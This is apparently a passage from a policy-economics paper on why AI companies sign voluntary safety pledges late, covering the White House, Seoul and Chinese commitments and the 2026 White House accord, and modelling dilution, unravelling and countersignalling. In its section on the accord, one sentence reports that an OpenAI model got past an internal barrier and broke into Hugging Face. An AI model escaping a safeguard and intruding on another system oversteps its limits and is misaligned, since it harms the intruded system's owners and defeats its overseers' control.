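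The word "frontier" also remained in two places after the revision. Signatories of either version promise to join a forum on "frontier AI safety", and the heading of the eighth commitment is "Develop and deploy frontier AI systems to help address society's greatest challenges". A reader who saw only that heading would assume that every signatory builds frontier systems. In the paragraph below it, companies agree only to "support research and development" of such systems, which Nvidia could reasonably claim to do by selling chips to the companies that build them. But headings are easier to quote than the paragraphs under them, and few investors or customers would have read as far as the scope clause.

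### What Seoul signatories say they have

The Seoul commitments go further in describing the companies that sign them. In AGORA's copy, the signatories undertake "to develop and deploy their frontier AI models and systems responsibly". The word "their" implies that they have such models and systems or soon will, since the promise would make little sense otherwise.

The text defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and all its references to models or systems mean frontier ones only. On a strict reading, very few companies have such a model at any one time, and a company that had one last year may not have one now. The definition doesn't specify a margin, so it is unclear whether a model that comes close to the best on most tasks counts as matching it.

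Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, and that promise makes no exception for companies without a frontier model. Each also agreed to assign staff and resources to the work, report publicly on how it is carrying out the commitments, and explain what part outsiders play. But the framework has to cover only frontier models, so a later signatory without one could honestly publish a document that sets out what it would do if it ever built one, and continue releasing its existing models as before.

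A follower that is trying to catch up may have more to do. Signatories promise to assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. A company training a model that might match the best therefore has duties before it knows whether the model will succeed. If the model falls short, it doesn't count as a frontier model and the duties lapse. The most demanding promise, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company can't keep below its own thresholds, also depends on having a model near the frontier.

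The next table shows whether each text's promises about particular models would apply to four possible releases by the company whose best model scored 60.

| New model | Its score | Best competing model | July 2023 | September 2023 | Seoul 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, small model | 50 | 100 | No | No | No |
| Next flagship | 70 | 100 | No | Yes | No |
| Flagship that draws level | 110 | 110 | Only if "current" means July 2023 | Yes | Yes |
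| Flagship that takes the lead | 130 | 120 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Seoul commitments restored a combination that the White House had dropped in September. Their promises about models require little of a follower for now, and their wording suggests that the company is at the frontier. A company that wanted to appear level with the leading developers without changing much would look for this combination.

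The Seoul text also repeats the eight White House commitments in condensed form, as best practices that signatories affirm. They apply to fewer models there than in the September text, because the Seoul definition of covered models governs the whole document. Cohere and IBM signed both texts. If IBM released a new model that was its own best but well behind the industry's best, the September text would require a public report on it and the Seoul text would not.

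This makes the Seoul commitments a better place than the second White House round to look for a claim of parity, but only four companies have joined them late. The text implies the same about a follower that signed on the first day, though such a follower may have had less chance to see who else was signing.

### What officials called them

The White House's fact sheet for the July round, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), described the first seven signatories as "seven leading AI companies". In its wording, the government's September announcement put the next group on the same level, calling them "additional industry leaders" and then "eight leading AI companies".

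A careful reader could still have found a ranking in the announcements. The September announcement also called the first group "seven top AI companies", but it didn't use "top" for the new eight. Both announcements mention a May 2023 meeting with "four American companies at the forefront of AI innovation" (Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI). The White House may not have intended a ranking, and press officers may just have wanted to avoid repeating a word. But all fifteen companies shared the label "leading", so it was the most useful one for a later signatory to repeat.

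The label "leading AI company" was also vague enough to be true. Nvidia led the market for AI chips, and Adobe and Salesforce were large software suppliers that were adding AI to their products. The label is accurate even for a company that leads in selling AI to banks but is far behind in training models. If a reader assumes that such a company has a model like GPT-4, neither the company nor the White House has lied.

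Officials used a more neutral word in the Seoul text, calling the signatories "organisations". NCC Group, a British cybersecurity company, called them "16 leading AI companies from around the world" in *Global AI tech companies unite in historic safety commitments for AI Development* (2024), which it published on the day of the announcement. NCC Group's chief scientist, Chris Anley, thought that signing had strategic benefits for the companies and that "it positions them at the cutting edge of AI". He also thought that the commitments would help them keep customers' confidence and that it was smart to engage with governments' concerns.

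At least two outside observers, Anley and Losey, connected signing with technical standing, one before any later company had signed and one on the day of a new framework. Neither cited anything a signatory had told him. Their comments are better evidence of how people might interpret a signature than of why a company would sign.

### What the companies said themselves

If later signatories wanted to be seen as level with OpenAI, they might be expected to mention it when they announced that they had signed. Nvidia did so in a post on the day of the September event, where it announced its support for the commitments and linked that support to its chief scientist's appearance before the Senate. The version republished by TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington's Efforts to Ensure AI Safety*, states that the administration released the commitments in July with support from Amazon, Anthropic,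 Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That passage presents Nvidia as supporting the same eight agreements and doesn't mention that the scope had changed.

That sentence puts Nvidia next to all seven first signatories, but any press officer explaining the commitments would write the same thing. Nvidia had little need to gain standing by association with model developers that depended on its chips. In *Testimony of Bill Dally*, given to a Senate subcommittee that day, Dally (2023) claimed a lead in Nvidia's own field, placing the company "at the forefront of accelerated computing", the use of specialised chips to speed up large calculations.

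Scale AI came closer to claiming status by association. *Our Commitments to Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called the company "grateful to join fellow industry leaders" and described it as "the data partner for the leading model developers". It presented those developers as customers, without naming them or claiming that Scale AI had a competing model. Most of the post is about testing models for safety, which Scale AI also offered as a service. The post also mentioned that the White House had announced Scale AI's selection to build the platform for a large public test of AI models that summer. A reader would conclude that Scale AI was important to the companies at the frontier and on good terms with the government. Both impressions could help it win business even if no one thought it was a frontier developer like OpenAI.

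Cohere had the most obvious reason to claim parity with the first seven signatories, because it competed with several of them in selling language models. But according to a summary of its post, Cohere presented its signature as part of a group of companies focused on enterprise AI, such as Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, which also signed in the second round. In an Axios interview days later, *Cohere CEO good regulation will make for better business* (2023), Aidan Gomez talked about protecting consumers and businesses and keeping customers' data from leaking. He thought talk of doomsday was largely a distraction from likelier harms such as misinformation and phishing. He also wanted official guidance on safeguards for medical and legal uses, because it would make customers more comfortable going ahead.

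Salesforce later published a more practical account, a white paper describing the company's progress on each of the eight commitments. Salesforce promoted the paper under a heading about trusted enterprise AI.

Among the three companies with announcements or interviews from September 2023, Nvidia named leading developers, while Scale AI and Cohere mainly discussed safety or customers. Scale AI would belong with Nvidia if its general reference to "leading model developers" is enough. Salesforce's later paper belongs with the statements about safety and customers.

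Three companies out of eight are too few to support a conclusion about the whole round. A search for a signing statement from IBM found none. The search didn't cover Adobe, Palantir or Stability AI, or the companies that joined the Seoul list late (Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI), so the count leaves out all six, though they may have made statements. The search also didn't cover G42, which was among the first sixteen companies at Seoul and so wouldn't count as a later signatory.

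Cohere made the clearest claim of parity about six weeks after the September event, in a written submission to senators dated 22 October. *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) opens by calling the company "a frontier foundational model developer" and states that its models compete with those of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. In the next sentence, Cohere says that it had signed the White House commitments.

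Cohere put its signature beside a claim to be at the frontier, in a document meant for politicians, as the claim-of-parity hypothesis would predict. But its claim to equal its competitors' technology rested on its models, its research staff and Gomez's part in inventing the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. The signature made Cohere look more responsible than the four competitors it had just named, because Cohere wrote that it was the only developer of large language models to have signed both the White House commitments and Canada's voluntary code.

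Cohere also keeps some distance from the leading developers in the rest of the submission. It stressed that it hadn't taken billions of dollars from a large technology company, said fear of AI-caused extinction might be a "convenient distraction for incumbents", and asked federal agencies to buy from newer companies. It wanted senators to see it as OpenAI's technological equal but a different kind of business. Being on the same list as OpenAI would have helped with the first aim but done little for the second.

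## When later signatories are likely

In the dilution model, a follower signs when V(q1 − q0), the benefit of signing, is greater than c + pD, the signing cost plus the expected loss from exposure. Late signatures should therefore be more common when V or q1 is higher, or when q0, c, p or D is lower. Several of these changes would also attract companies with other motives. A company that only wants to please a regulator also prefers an undemanding pledge, so a cluster of late signatures on undemanding pledges wouldn't show that the companies wanted to look like OpenAI.

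### What makes a signature worth having

A follower gains more from a list with many leading developers on it. In the earlier example with an exposure cost of 20, q1 has to be above 0.4, so the list must have fewer than 1.5 followers per leading developer.

Newspapers may slow this dilution, because they name the most famous signatories and skip the rest. When Apple signed the White House commitments in July 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported that it was joining Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI "among several others". Palantir and Salesforce had signed too, but the report didn't name them, so it gave readers no reason to think less of Apple's signature on their account. But the Reuters report, Ayyub and Shakil's *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks*, also named Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, so some readers saw a more mixed group.

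The signature must also be seen by people who can't judge the company's models themselves. When a company has announced a model but not released it, that includes nearly everyone, because customers can't try the model and independent testers can't score it. The company can sign a pledge at any time, so if companies sign to look capable, more should sign shortly before a major release than shortly after one.

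The standing gained by signing is probably most valuable to a company that needs strangers to trust it soon, because it is raising money, bidding for a contract or entering a foreign market. A Chinese developer that few people in Europe have heard of might benefit from appearing on a British government list with OpenAI and Google. However, young AI companies are almost always raising money or looking for customers, so most late signatories will meet this condition whatever their reasons for signing.

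### What makes it easy to sign

Pledges that require less should attract more later signatories. The 2023 White House commitments, which required no audit, gained nine later signatories in a year. The 2026 accord, which requires an external auditor, had gained none after nine weeks. That is a short time, but the second group of companies joined the 2023 commitments in less than eight weeks. The comparison depends heavily on whether officials have asked anyone else to sign the accord, and nobody has reported that they have.

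Weak checking makes it safer for a company to sign a commitment without keeping it. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the government that access. A company deciding whether to sign at Seoul a few weeks later could reasonably have concluded that nobody would act quickly if it fell short.

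Companies can sign later only if the convener lets them, so more can follow when the invitation is open to everyone. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reported for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that the people behind the commitments approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit. Only Zhipu AI signed in time. Two other Chinese developers joined nine months later, so the convener was evidently still willing to add names.

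### Dates and the threat of regulation

A company can put off signing a voluntary pledge indefinitely, so it is more likely to sign when an event sets a date. Before a summit, officials want something to announce and journalists are already writing about AI safety. A product launch also gives the company a reason to think about its reputation. But the government may choose the date, as it did for the second White House round.

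Companies may also sign because they expect regulation. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) stated that the government was moving "urgently on regulatory action", and President Biden issued an executive order on AI the following month. Wang and colleagues note that the companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect. A company might sign to show that regulation is unnecessary, or to gain some influence over it. Ee and O'Brien thought in 2023 that the commitments could become either a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it.

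Google, Microsoft and xAI joined the US government's voluntary programme for testing models before release in May 2026. At the time, the administration was reportedly considering an executive order on how to vet models, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Google MS xAI CAISI Early Model Access May 2026* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had made agreements with the government's testing institute by the end of 2024. Google hardly needed to join to prove that it could build powerful models, so its case shows that a company can join late without wanting to claim parity with earlier signatories.

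The threat of regulation grew again in November 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that California had proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI labs, and that an updated federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, had appeared in Congress. Two weeks later, the White House accord still had only its first six signatories. This is weak evidence against the idea that a threat of regulation brings in late signatories, although two weeks gives a company's lawyers little time to review an accord.

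### When absence starts to look bad

A company may also sign because people have begun to wonder why it hasn't. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described the logic, which economists call unravelling, in 1981. Suppose five sellers have goods worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Buyers can't see the difference, but any seller can prove the value of its goods at no cost. If nobody offers proof, buyers assume the average, 60, so the two best sellers gain by offering it. The average of the remaining three is 40, so the seller with goods worth 60 offers proof as well. That leaves an average of 30, and the seller with goods worth 40 does the same. Only the worst seller stays silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that its goods are worth 20.

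A missing signature can look like that last seller's silence. In the dilution model, this lowers q0, the chance that a company that hasn't signed is a leading developer. If q0 falls from 0.1 to 0, a follower gains by signing when q1 is above 0.3, instead of 0.4. At an exposure cost of 20, sixteen followers then sign instead of ten.

Strictly, q0 falls when leading developers sign, and followers have little effect on it. Suppose ten of a hundred companies are leading developers. If seven of the ten sign, three of the remaining 93 companies are leading developers, or about 3%. If twenty followers then sign as well, the share rises to three in 73, or about 4%, so not signing becomes slightly less damaging. Few people make this calculation, though. They are more likely to notice that a familiar name is missing from a list that seems to include everyone else, and that impression grows as followers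 join.

Dilution has the opposite effect, and in this example it is much stronger. The fall in q0 adds at most 10 to the benefit of signing, while dilution has cut the benefit from 77.5 to 31.2 by the time ten followers have joined. So signing stops at sixteen instead of continuing until only the weakest company is left. In the sellers' example, a bad seller has no proof to offer, but any follower the government accepts can sign a pledge.

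The result changes if not signing also makes a company look careless or loses it contracts. Suppose each follower loses 30 in goodwill by not signing. That equals the signing cost and the exposure cost combined, so with q0 at 0 every follower gains by signing, no matter how diluted the list is. Outsiders can learn almost nothing about capability from a signature on such a list. Companies sign it to avoid suspicion, so late signatures would be poor evidence that the signers are claiming parity.

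A company's absence looks bad only if outsiders believe it could have signed. In 2023 the White House chose which companies to approach, so anyone who knew this could assume that a missing company hadn't been invited. A smaller company's absence also looks better when leading companies stay away too, as Microsoft and Amazon did from the 2026 accord.

### Apple in July 2024

The White House announced on 26 July 2024 that Apple had signed the voluntary AI safety commitments. The announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), described the fifteen earlier signatories as "leading U.S. AI companies" and presented Apple's signature as a further endorsement.

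Apple was then preparing Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices. Wang and colleagues say Apple signed after launching it, but they must mean after announcing it. Three days after Apple signed, Crouse (2024) reported in *Apple Joins Voluntary U.S. Government Commitment to AI Safety* that iPhone users would have to wait until October to use the features. Apple therefore signed after people had heard about its AI but before most of them could try it, which is when a company that wanted to look capable would be expected to sign. Apple was better known for phones than for language models, so being listed among the country's leading AI companies could also have helped it.

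The White House's reporting schedule may explain the date of Apple's signing. Biden had signed his executive order on 30 October 2023, and the White House used the July fact sheet to report that federal agencies had finished every task due within 270 days, a period that ended on 26 July 2024. The White House was publishing this progress report in any case, and a famous new signatory made it more newsworthy. Apple may have agreed some time before, or officials may have asked it to hurry.

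Apple's absence had also become harder to explain. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had all signed, and once Apple had an AI product to sell, journalists could ask why it hadn't signed. They would probably have wondered about its attitude to safety more than its models. Customers who were about to get AI features on their phones might have wanted reassurance too.

Apple had been a top tech company for decades when The Washington Times wrote that it had "joined the ranks of top tech companies". Any reputation it borrowed by signing would not have lasted long, because customers would find out within months how good its AI was. Apple seems at least as likely to have signed to avoid awkward questions as to claim equal standing with earlier signatories, though there is no direct evidence for either motive.

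### The four additions to the Seoul list

Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI and Nvidia joined the Seoul list with very little publicity. The UK government's page records the change of 7 February 2025 in one line that mentions "additional organisations" without naming them. MLex noticed the update and asked the British technology ministry for comment, but the ministry didn't respond. Joining this way would have done little to impress the public, unless the companies also announced it themselves.

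Magic and the two Chinese developers fit the hypothesis best, because the Seoul text implies that its signatories have frontier models, and all three had reason to want people to believe they did. Magic, for example, was a start-up signing alongside much larger companies. But a company that really expects to build artificial general intelligence also has a good reason to promise to check for dangerous capabilities.

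MiniMax makes language models and chatbots that play characters, and Alibaba and Tencent have invested in it. 01.AI specialises in open-source language models, and its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, is a former executive of Google and Microsoft. The two companies may have wanted to appear level with OpenAI, but Zhipu, until then the only Chinese signatory, was a closer rival, and they may simply have wanted whatever it had gained from signing. The British government also had reason to want them to sign because, as Singer points out, the commitments were of limited use without companies from the world's second AI power.

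Nvidia fits less well. Its share price had just fallen sharply after DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released an app whose model reportedly didn't need Nvidia's most powerful chips. Nvidia seems likelier to have wanted good relations with governments than to remind investors of its importance, since few investors would have been reading a British government web page. It had already signed the White House commitments late.

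The four companies have so little in common that they probably didn't share a motive. The simplest explanation for why they appeared on the list together is that the Paris summit was approaching.

### The Chinese commitments

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, announced the commitments. An industry alliance guided by the ministry led the effort.

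Singer compared the Chinese text with the Seoul commitments and found similar promises, sometimes in identical language. Both sets of signatories promised to look for severe threats by attacking their own models, to be open about what their models can and can't do, and to set up internal safety teams. He concluded that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese text. The Chinese companies promised more on data security and open-source models, but the Seoul signatories went further on red lines, the levels of risk at which a company must act.

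Singer's explanation is mostly about the Chinese state. Policy ideas last longer in China if people can trace them to Chinese roots, so the government often starts a domestic version before joining an international effort. It launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. The red lines may be missing because the government wanted to show it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

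The companies also had reason to expect regulation. In 2019 and 2020 the same alliance produced recommendations and a self-discipline pledge, which became a basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that remembered this might have treated the new pledge as an early draft of the law. Singer says less about what individual companies wanted, and the companies' close ties to the government make it hard to tell whether they signed by choice or at officials' request.

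A wish to claim parity with American developers explains this case poorly. The Chinese companies signed a separate, domestic document, so their names didn't appear alongside OpenAI's. DeepSeek was little known abroad when it signed, and it became famous the next month by releasing one of the world's best open-source models. Such a release supports a claim to parity far more convincingly than a pledge does. A weaker Chinese developer might have wanted to appear level with stronger Chinese ones, but Singer's account contains no evidence on that.

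### What keeps companies off a list

A group can limit dilution by vetting companies before they join. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did this when they founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, five days after the first White House commitments. Amazon, Meta and Inflection, the other first signatories, weren't among the founders.

Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders' joint announcement, limited membership to organizations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to support the Forum's work. The founders defined frontier models as ones that exceed the most advanced existing models. Read literally, this definition excludes almost every developer, including a founder whose competitor has just released a better model.

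The Frontier Model Forum now uses an easier test, set out in *Our mission*. A model counts if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. Suppose the best model of a year ago scores 100 and today's best scores 140. A company whose model scores 105 could qualify, although it is far behind. The Forum chose this definition to include more companies that could contribute. A member can therefore be up to about a year behind the leaders.

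The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists further conditions: a company has to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, support outside research, and fund the Forum for at least three years. The funding is probably not the main obstacle. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $3 million for 2025. If the six members contributed all of it equally, each paid about $500,000.

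Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul commitments. According to the Forum, they had to show that they were building toward frontier models or already deploying them, so a company could be admitted before it had caught up with the leading developers. Meta's representative talked about sharing good safety practice, and Amazon's talked about safety standards and customers' trust. Neither mentioned standing, but a company that cared about it would be unlikely to say so in a press release.

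No other company is known to have joined since. The six were still the only members in June 2025, and the board members listed that December came from the same six companies. As of September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* included no announcement of a new member. In the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, from late 2026, representatives of every member except Meta praised the Forum's new work, though Meta's absence isn't evidence that it has left.

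The White House list grew from seven companies to sixteen in a year, while the Forum has grown from four to six in more than three years. This difference is consistent with the Forum's entry criteria keeping later companies out. But it is unclear whether xAI and Nvidia, which aren't members, ever applied. Some companies may not want to join a group that their competitors founded.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan a stricter body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* compares it to FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. The authority would set qualifications for auditors and define how voluntary commitments should work in practice, according to Asianet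 Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. Qualified auditors and defined commitments would make it riskier for a company to sign and do nothing.

The three companies also have a reason to welcome other signatories. The White House reportedly told them to find consensus in the industry before the government would get involved. They can't demonstrate consensus by themselves, so they may accept a weaker signal of standing in return for official backing.

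American law may also discourage empty promises. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the commission has used it against companies that broke their privacy promises or falsely claimed to take part in voluntary programmes for transferring personal data from Europe. A company that publicly agrees to test its models but doesn't might face a similar complaint. The commission would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them, which is difficult when the promise is vague or few customers have heard of it.

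Companies can also face penalties for exaggerating to investors. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had overstated their use of AI. But they had made explicit claims, which a company that only signs a pledge has not. Liability is therefore more likely to deter companies that don't expect to keep their promises than those with weak models. It might also deter some careful companies with cautious lawyers.

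### Promising and then cheating

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, use a mathematical model to study what happens when companies can make a safety promise and break it. Two developers race for a large prize over about a hundred rounds. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions or skips them. Skipping them saves money and speeds up its work, by half in the main example, but a developer that keeps doing so may lose everything in a disaster.

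With the paper's numbers and a 60% risk of disaster, two careful developers each earn an average of 51 per round. If one of them skips the precautions, it can expect about 61 and the careful one gets 0.6. If both skip them, each can expect about 31. Each developer does better by skipping, whatever the other does, so both end up with about 31 instead of 51.

Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to be careful. The promise takes effect only if both agree, and a developer can follow one of five strategies:

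- promise, keep the promise, and punish a partner that breaks it
- promise and keep the promise, but leave punishment to others
- promise and then skip the precautions anyway
- refuse to promise and skip the precautions openly
- refuse to promise and be careful regardless

Developers tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. Punishment slows both the cheat and the developer that punishes. Suppose it cuts the cheat's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the honest developer by 0.3, from 1 to 0.7, it still wins the race. If punishing slows it by 1, it stops altogether. The simulations show the same pattern: honest developers that punish do best at intermediate levels of risk when punishing slows them only slightly, and some cheats survive when it slows them a lot.

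Han and colleagues found that punishment by an outside institution, which can be done without slowing any competitor, works about as well. When they halved the institution's penalty, so that a cheat was only as fast as an honest developer, the promises did less to improve safety at intermediate risk. At low risk, developers that refuse to promise and skip the precautions do best, and at high risk developers take precautions without promising.

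The model assumes that all developers are equally able and have no investors or ministers to impress, so it can't show whether companies sign to claim parity. It does suggest why companies could continue to sign commitments they don't keep. Under the current frameworks, no body punishes signatories that break their commitments, and a signatory that exposes another spends time and makes an enemy. Han and colleagues suggest that reputational damage might serve as the punishment, but that requires someone to discover the breach and make it public.

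The commitments in the model also work partly because a developer that wants to take risks can refuse to promise without being punished. If a company loses customers or contracts by staying off a real list, it is less free to refuse honestly, and some companies that would have stayed off may sign without changing what they do. A government that presses every company to sign could therefore get more signatories but also more broken promises.

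The table lists the conditions, the effect each should have if the others stay the same, and what would count against it.

| Condition | Expected effect on late signing | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Many leading developers in the first group | More followers sign | Followers join lists without leading developers just as readily |
| An audience that can't judge the models | More followers sign, especially before a release | Companies sign as often after independent test results appear as before |
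| Low obligations | More followers sign | A framework gains followers at the same rate after it adds audits or deadlines |
| Weak checking | More followers sign | Signing doesn't slow down after someone exposes a signatory |
| An open invitation | More followers sign | A list that any company can join stays short for years |
| A summit or product launch | Signatures cluster just before the date | Signatures are spread evenly over the year |
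| A need for funding, contracts or foreign markets | More followers sign | Companies without such a need sign as often |
| A threat of regulation | More companies of every kind sign | Signing continues at the same rate after the threat recedes |
| Few leading developers left outside | More followers sign, until dilution outweighs the stigma | Followers stay off an open list that every leading developer has signed |
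| Many followers already on the list | Fewer followers sign, unless absence is costly in other ways | The list grows just as fast as it fills with followers, though absence costs them nothing |
| Entry criteria | Fewer followers join | A group with strict criteria gains followers as fast as an open list |
| Audits, sanctions or legal liability | Fewer companies sign without intending to comply | Companies with a record of broken promises sign as readily as before |

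## Why some leading companies do not sign

Microsoft and Amazon signed the White House commitments in 2023 and the Seoul commitments in 2024, but neither signed the White House accord in September 2026. Meta signed the accord but had refused the European code of practice the year before. If signing makes a company look advanced, it is puzzling that such prominent companies did not always sign, at least where they had the chance.

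A well-known company may not sign because it has little to prove. Not signing carries a stigma only when outsiders know little about a company and assume the worst, and most people know a good deal about Microsoft.

### Countersignalling

Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too Cool for School?*, changed Spence's model by giving the audience some other, imperfect information about each sender. They found that middling senders may then signal to avoid being mistaken for weak ones, while the strongest don't signal. The other information will probably set the strongest apart from the weak anyway, and their confidence in not signalling sets them apart from the middling. The economists call this countersignalling. In one of their examples, the newly rich show off their money and the old rich don't. Participants in their experiment learned to countersignal.

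Suppose outsiders would value a leading developer at 100, a middling one at 60 and a weak one at 0 if they knew which was which. There are as many leading companies as weak ones. The government invites only leading and middling companies to sign a pledge, and signing costs 5. Outsiders also form an impression of each company from news and test results, which is favourable for 95% of leading companies, half of middling ones and 5% of weak ones.

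If outsiders expect only middling companies to sign, they value any signatory at 60, which leaves the company 55 after the cost of signing. They value a company that hasn't signed at 95 if their impression of it is favourable and at 5 if it isn't. A middling company can expect an average of 50 without signing, so it signs. A leading company can expect 90.5 without signing, so it stays out, and the outsiders' expectation is correct.

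Countersignalling works only if the general impression of a company is fairly reliable. If the impression were favourable for 60% of leading companies and 40% of weak ones, a leading company could expect 52 by staying away and would do better to sign. Staying away becomes the better choice at about 66%. Countersignalling also depends on weak companies not being invited, because they would sign if they could, and a signature would then no longer distinguish middling companies from them. A leading company therefore has most to gain from countersignalling when the list excludes weak companies but admits middling ones.

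Leading AI companies have mostly signed. OpenAI and Anthropic signed all six frameworks, including the Paris Call, which Synthesia and the Italian developer Domyn also signed. Few companies had less need of a signature to prove that they could build powerful models. They may sign for other reasons, such as good relations with governments, or because outsiders now expect leading developers to sign, in which case not signing would no longer suggest confidence.

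### How the White House accord came about

Mark Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at President Trump's state dinner for China's President Xi on 24 September 2026, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), a report for the news site Semafor, traces the idea for the accord to that conversation. Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang of Nvidia about principles that the big AI companies could accept, and sent a draft to other executives. Huang helped gather support.

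Stan reports that Semafor had one source for this account and two more who confirmed it. Politico confirmed it later that day, citing five people familiar with the meeting, and described Zuckerberg as the chief architect of the accord. Two of the five said Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. All the sources were anonymous and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but the two outlets agree on the main points.

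Trump and the six executives signed the accord on 29 September, after a White House lunch and five days after the dinner. The text, about 300 words long, asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of controls: monitoring, an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee. The monitoring covers areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies should also make sure their models don't hack into other systems.

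It is less clear how firmly the companies bound themselves. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, notes that the accord describes what companies "should" do. But the longer extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) include the sentence "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might make sense to make the four steps law over time. The accord contained no penalties or timetable.

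The accord probably required little new work at first. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the practices were already in place at the six companies, and Eastland notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to use independent evaluators. Deutscher adds that existing safeguards don't always work. OpenAI's model had got past an internal barrier before it broke into Hugging Face. The external audit could be expensive if the auditor examined such failures closely, but much cheaper if the auditor only checked that a company had written procedures.

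The timetable came on 3 December, when officials met representatives of the signatories. The White House named the same six companies, and no other company is known to have signed. CNA reports deadlines of 31 December 2026 for the internal team and auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards, and says each company was also to announce by the end of December a process for putting its controls in place. The companies would also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, a softer promise than the others. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. The accord is still nonbinding, but a missed deadline will be easy to notice.

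### Microsoft and Amazon at the lunch

Nearly two dozen executives attended the lunch, so most left without signing. Those who didn't sign included Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of the chip companies AMD and Broadcom and the software companies Palantir and Palo Alto Networks. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon appears to have explained publicly why it didn't sign.

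Microsoft probably had the chance to sign. The Vietnamese article *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, citing Business Insider, reports that Huang sought support from several executives, including Nadella. The article doesn't mention Bezos, so it is less certain that anyone asked Amazon. Apple wasn't at the lunch.

Haste could explain why Microsoft and Amazon did not sign on the day, but it is a weak explanation. Five days is a short time for a large company to decide whether to hire an outside auditor and give a board committee new duties, and Bezos, who had stopped being Amazon's chief executive in 2021, may not have wanted to commit the company at a lunch. But Google, Meta and Nvidia are also large listed companies, and they signed within the same five days. Haste is an even weaker explanation for why Microsoft and Amazon did not sign in December, when they had had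 more than nine weeks to decide.

The accord may also suit them less well than it suits OpenAI. Both train models, but they also run large cloud businesses that supply other developers' models. Crowell & Moring point out that many more companies deploy frontier models than train them, and that it is not yet clear whether deployers will adopt the accord. Before signing, Microsoft's lawyers would want to know whether its auditor would have to examine OpenAI's models on Microsoft's servers or only Microsoft's own models, and the accord's 300 words left little room for an answer.

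Microsoft and Amazon might also have worried about legal risk. Competitors who meet regularly to agree on standards can run into antitrust law, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued AI developers over alleged coordination to slow the pace of development. A company can reduce that risk by staying out of the meetings, and it also avoids making a public promise that a regulator could later call deceptive. The six signatories faced the same risks, so these can explain Microsoft's and Amazon's absence only if the two were more cautious or had less to gain.

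It seems unlikely that Microsoft objected to safety controls in general. Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices* reports that in the same week Nadella stressed that companies must be able to govern what AI agents do. Six weeks later Microsoft signed the Paris Call, whose signatories agreed to some independent testing.

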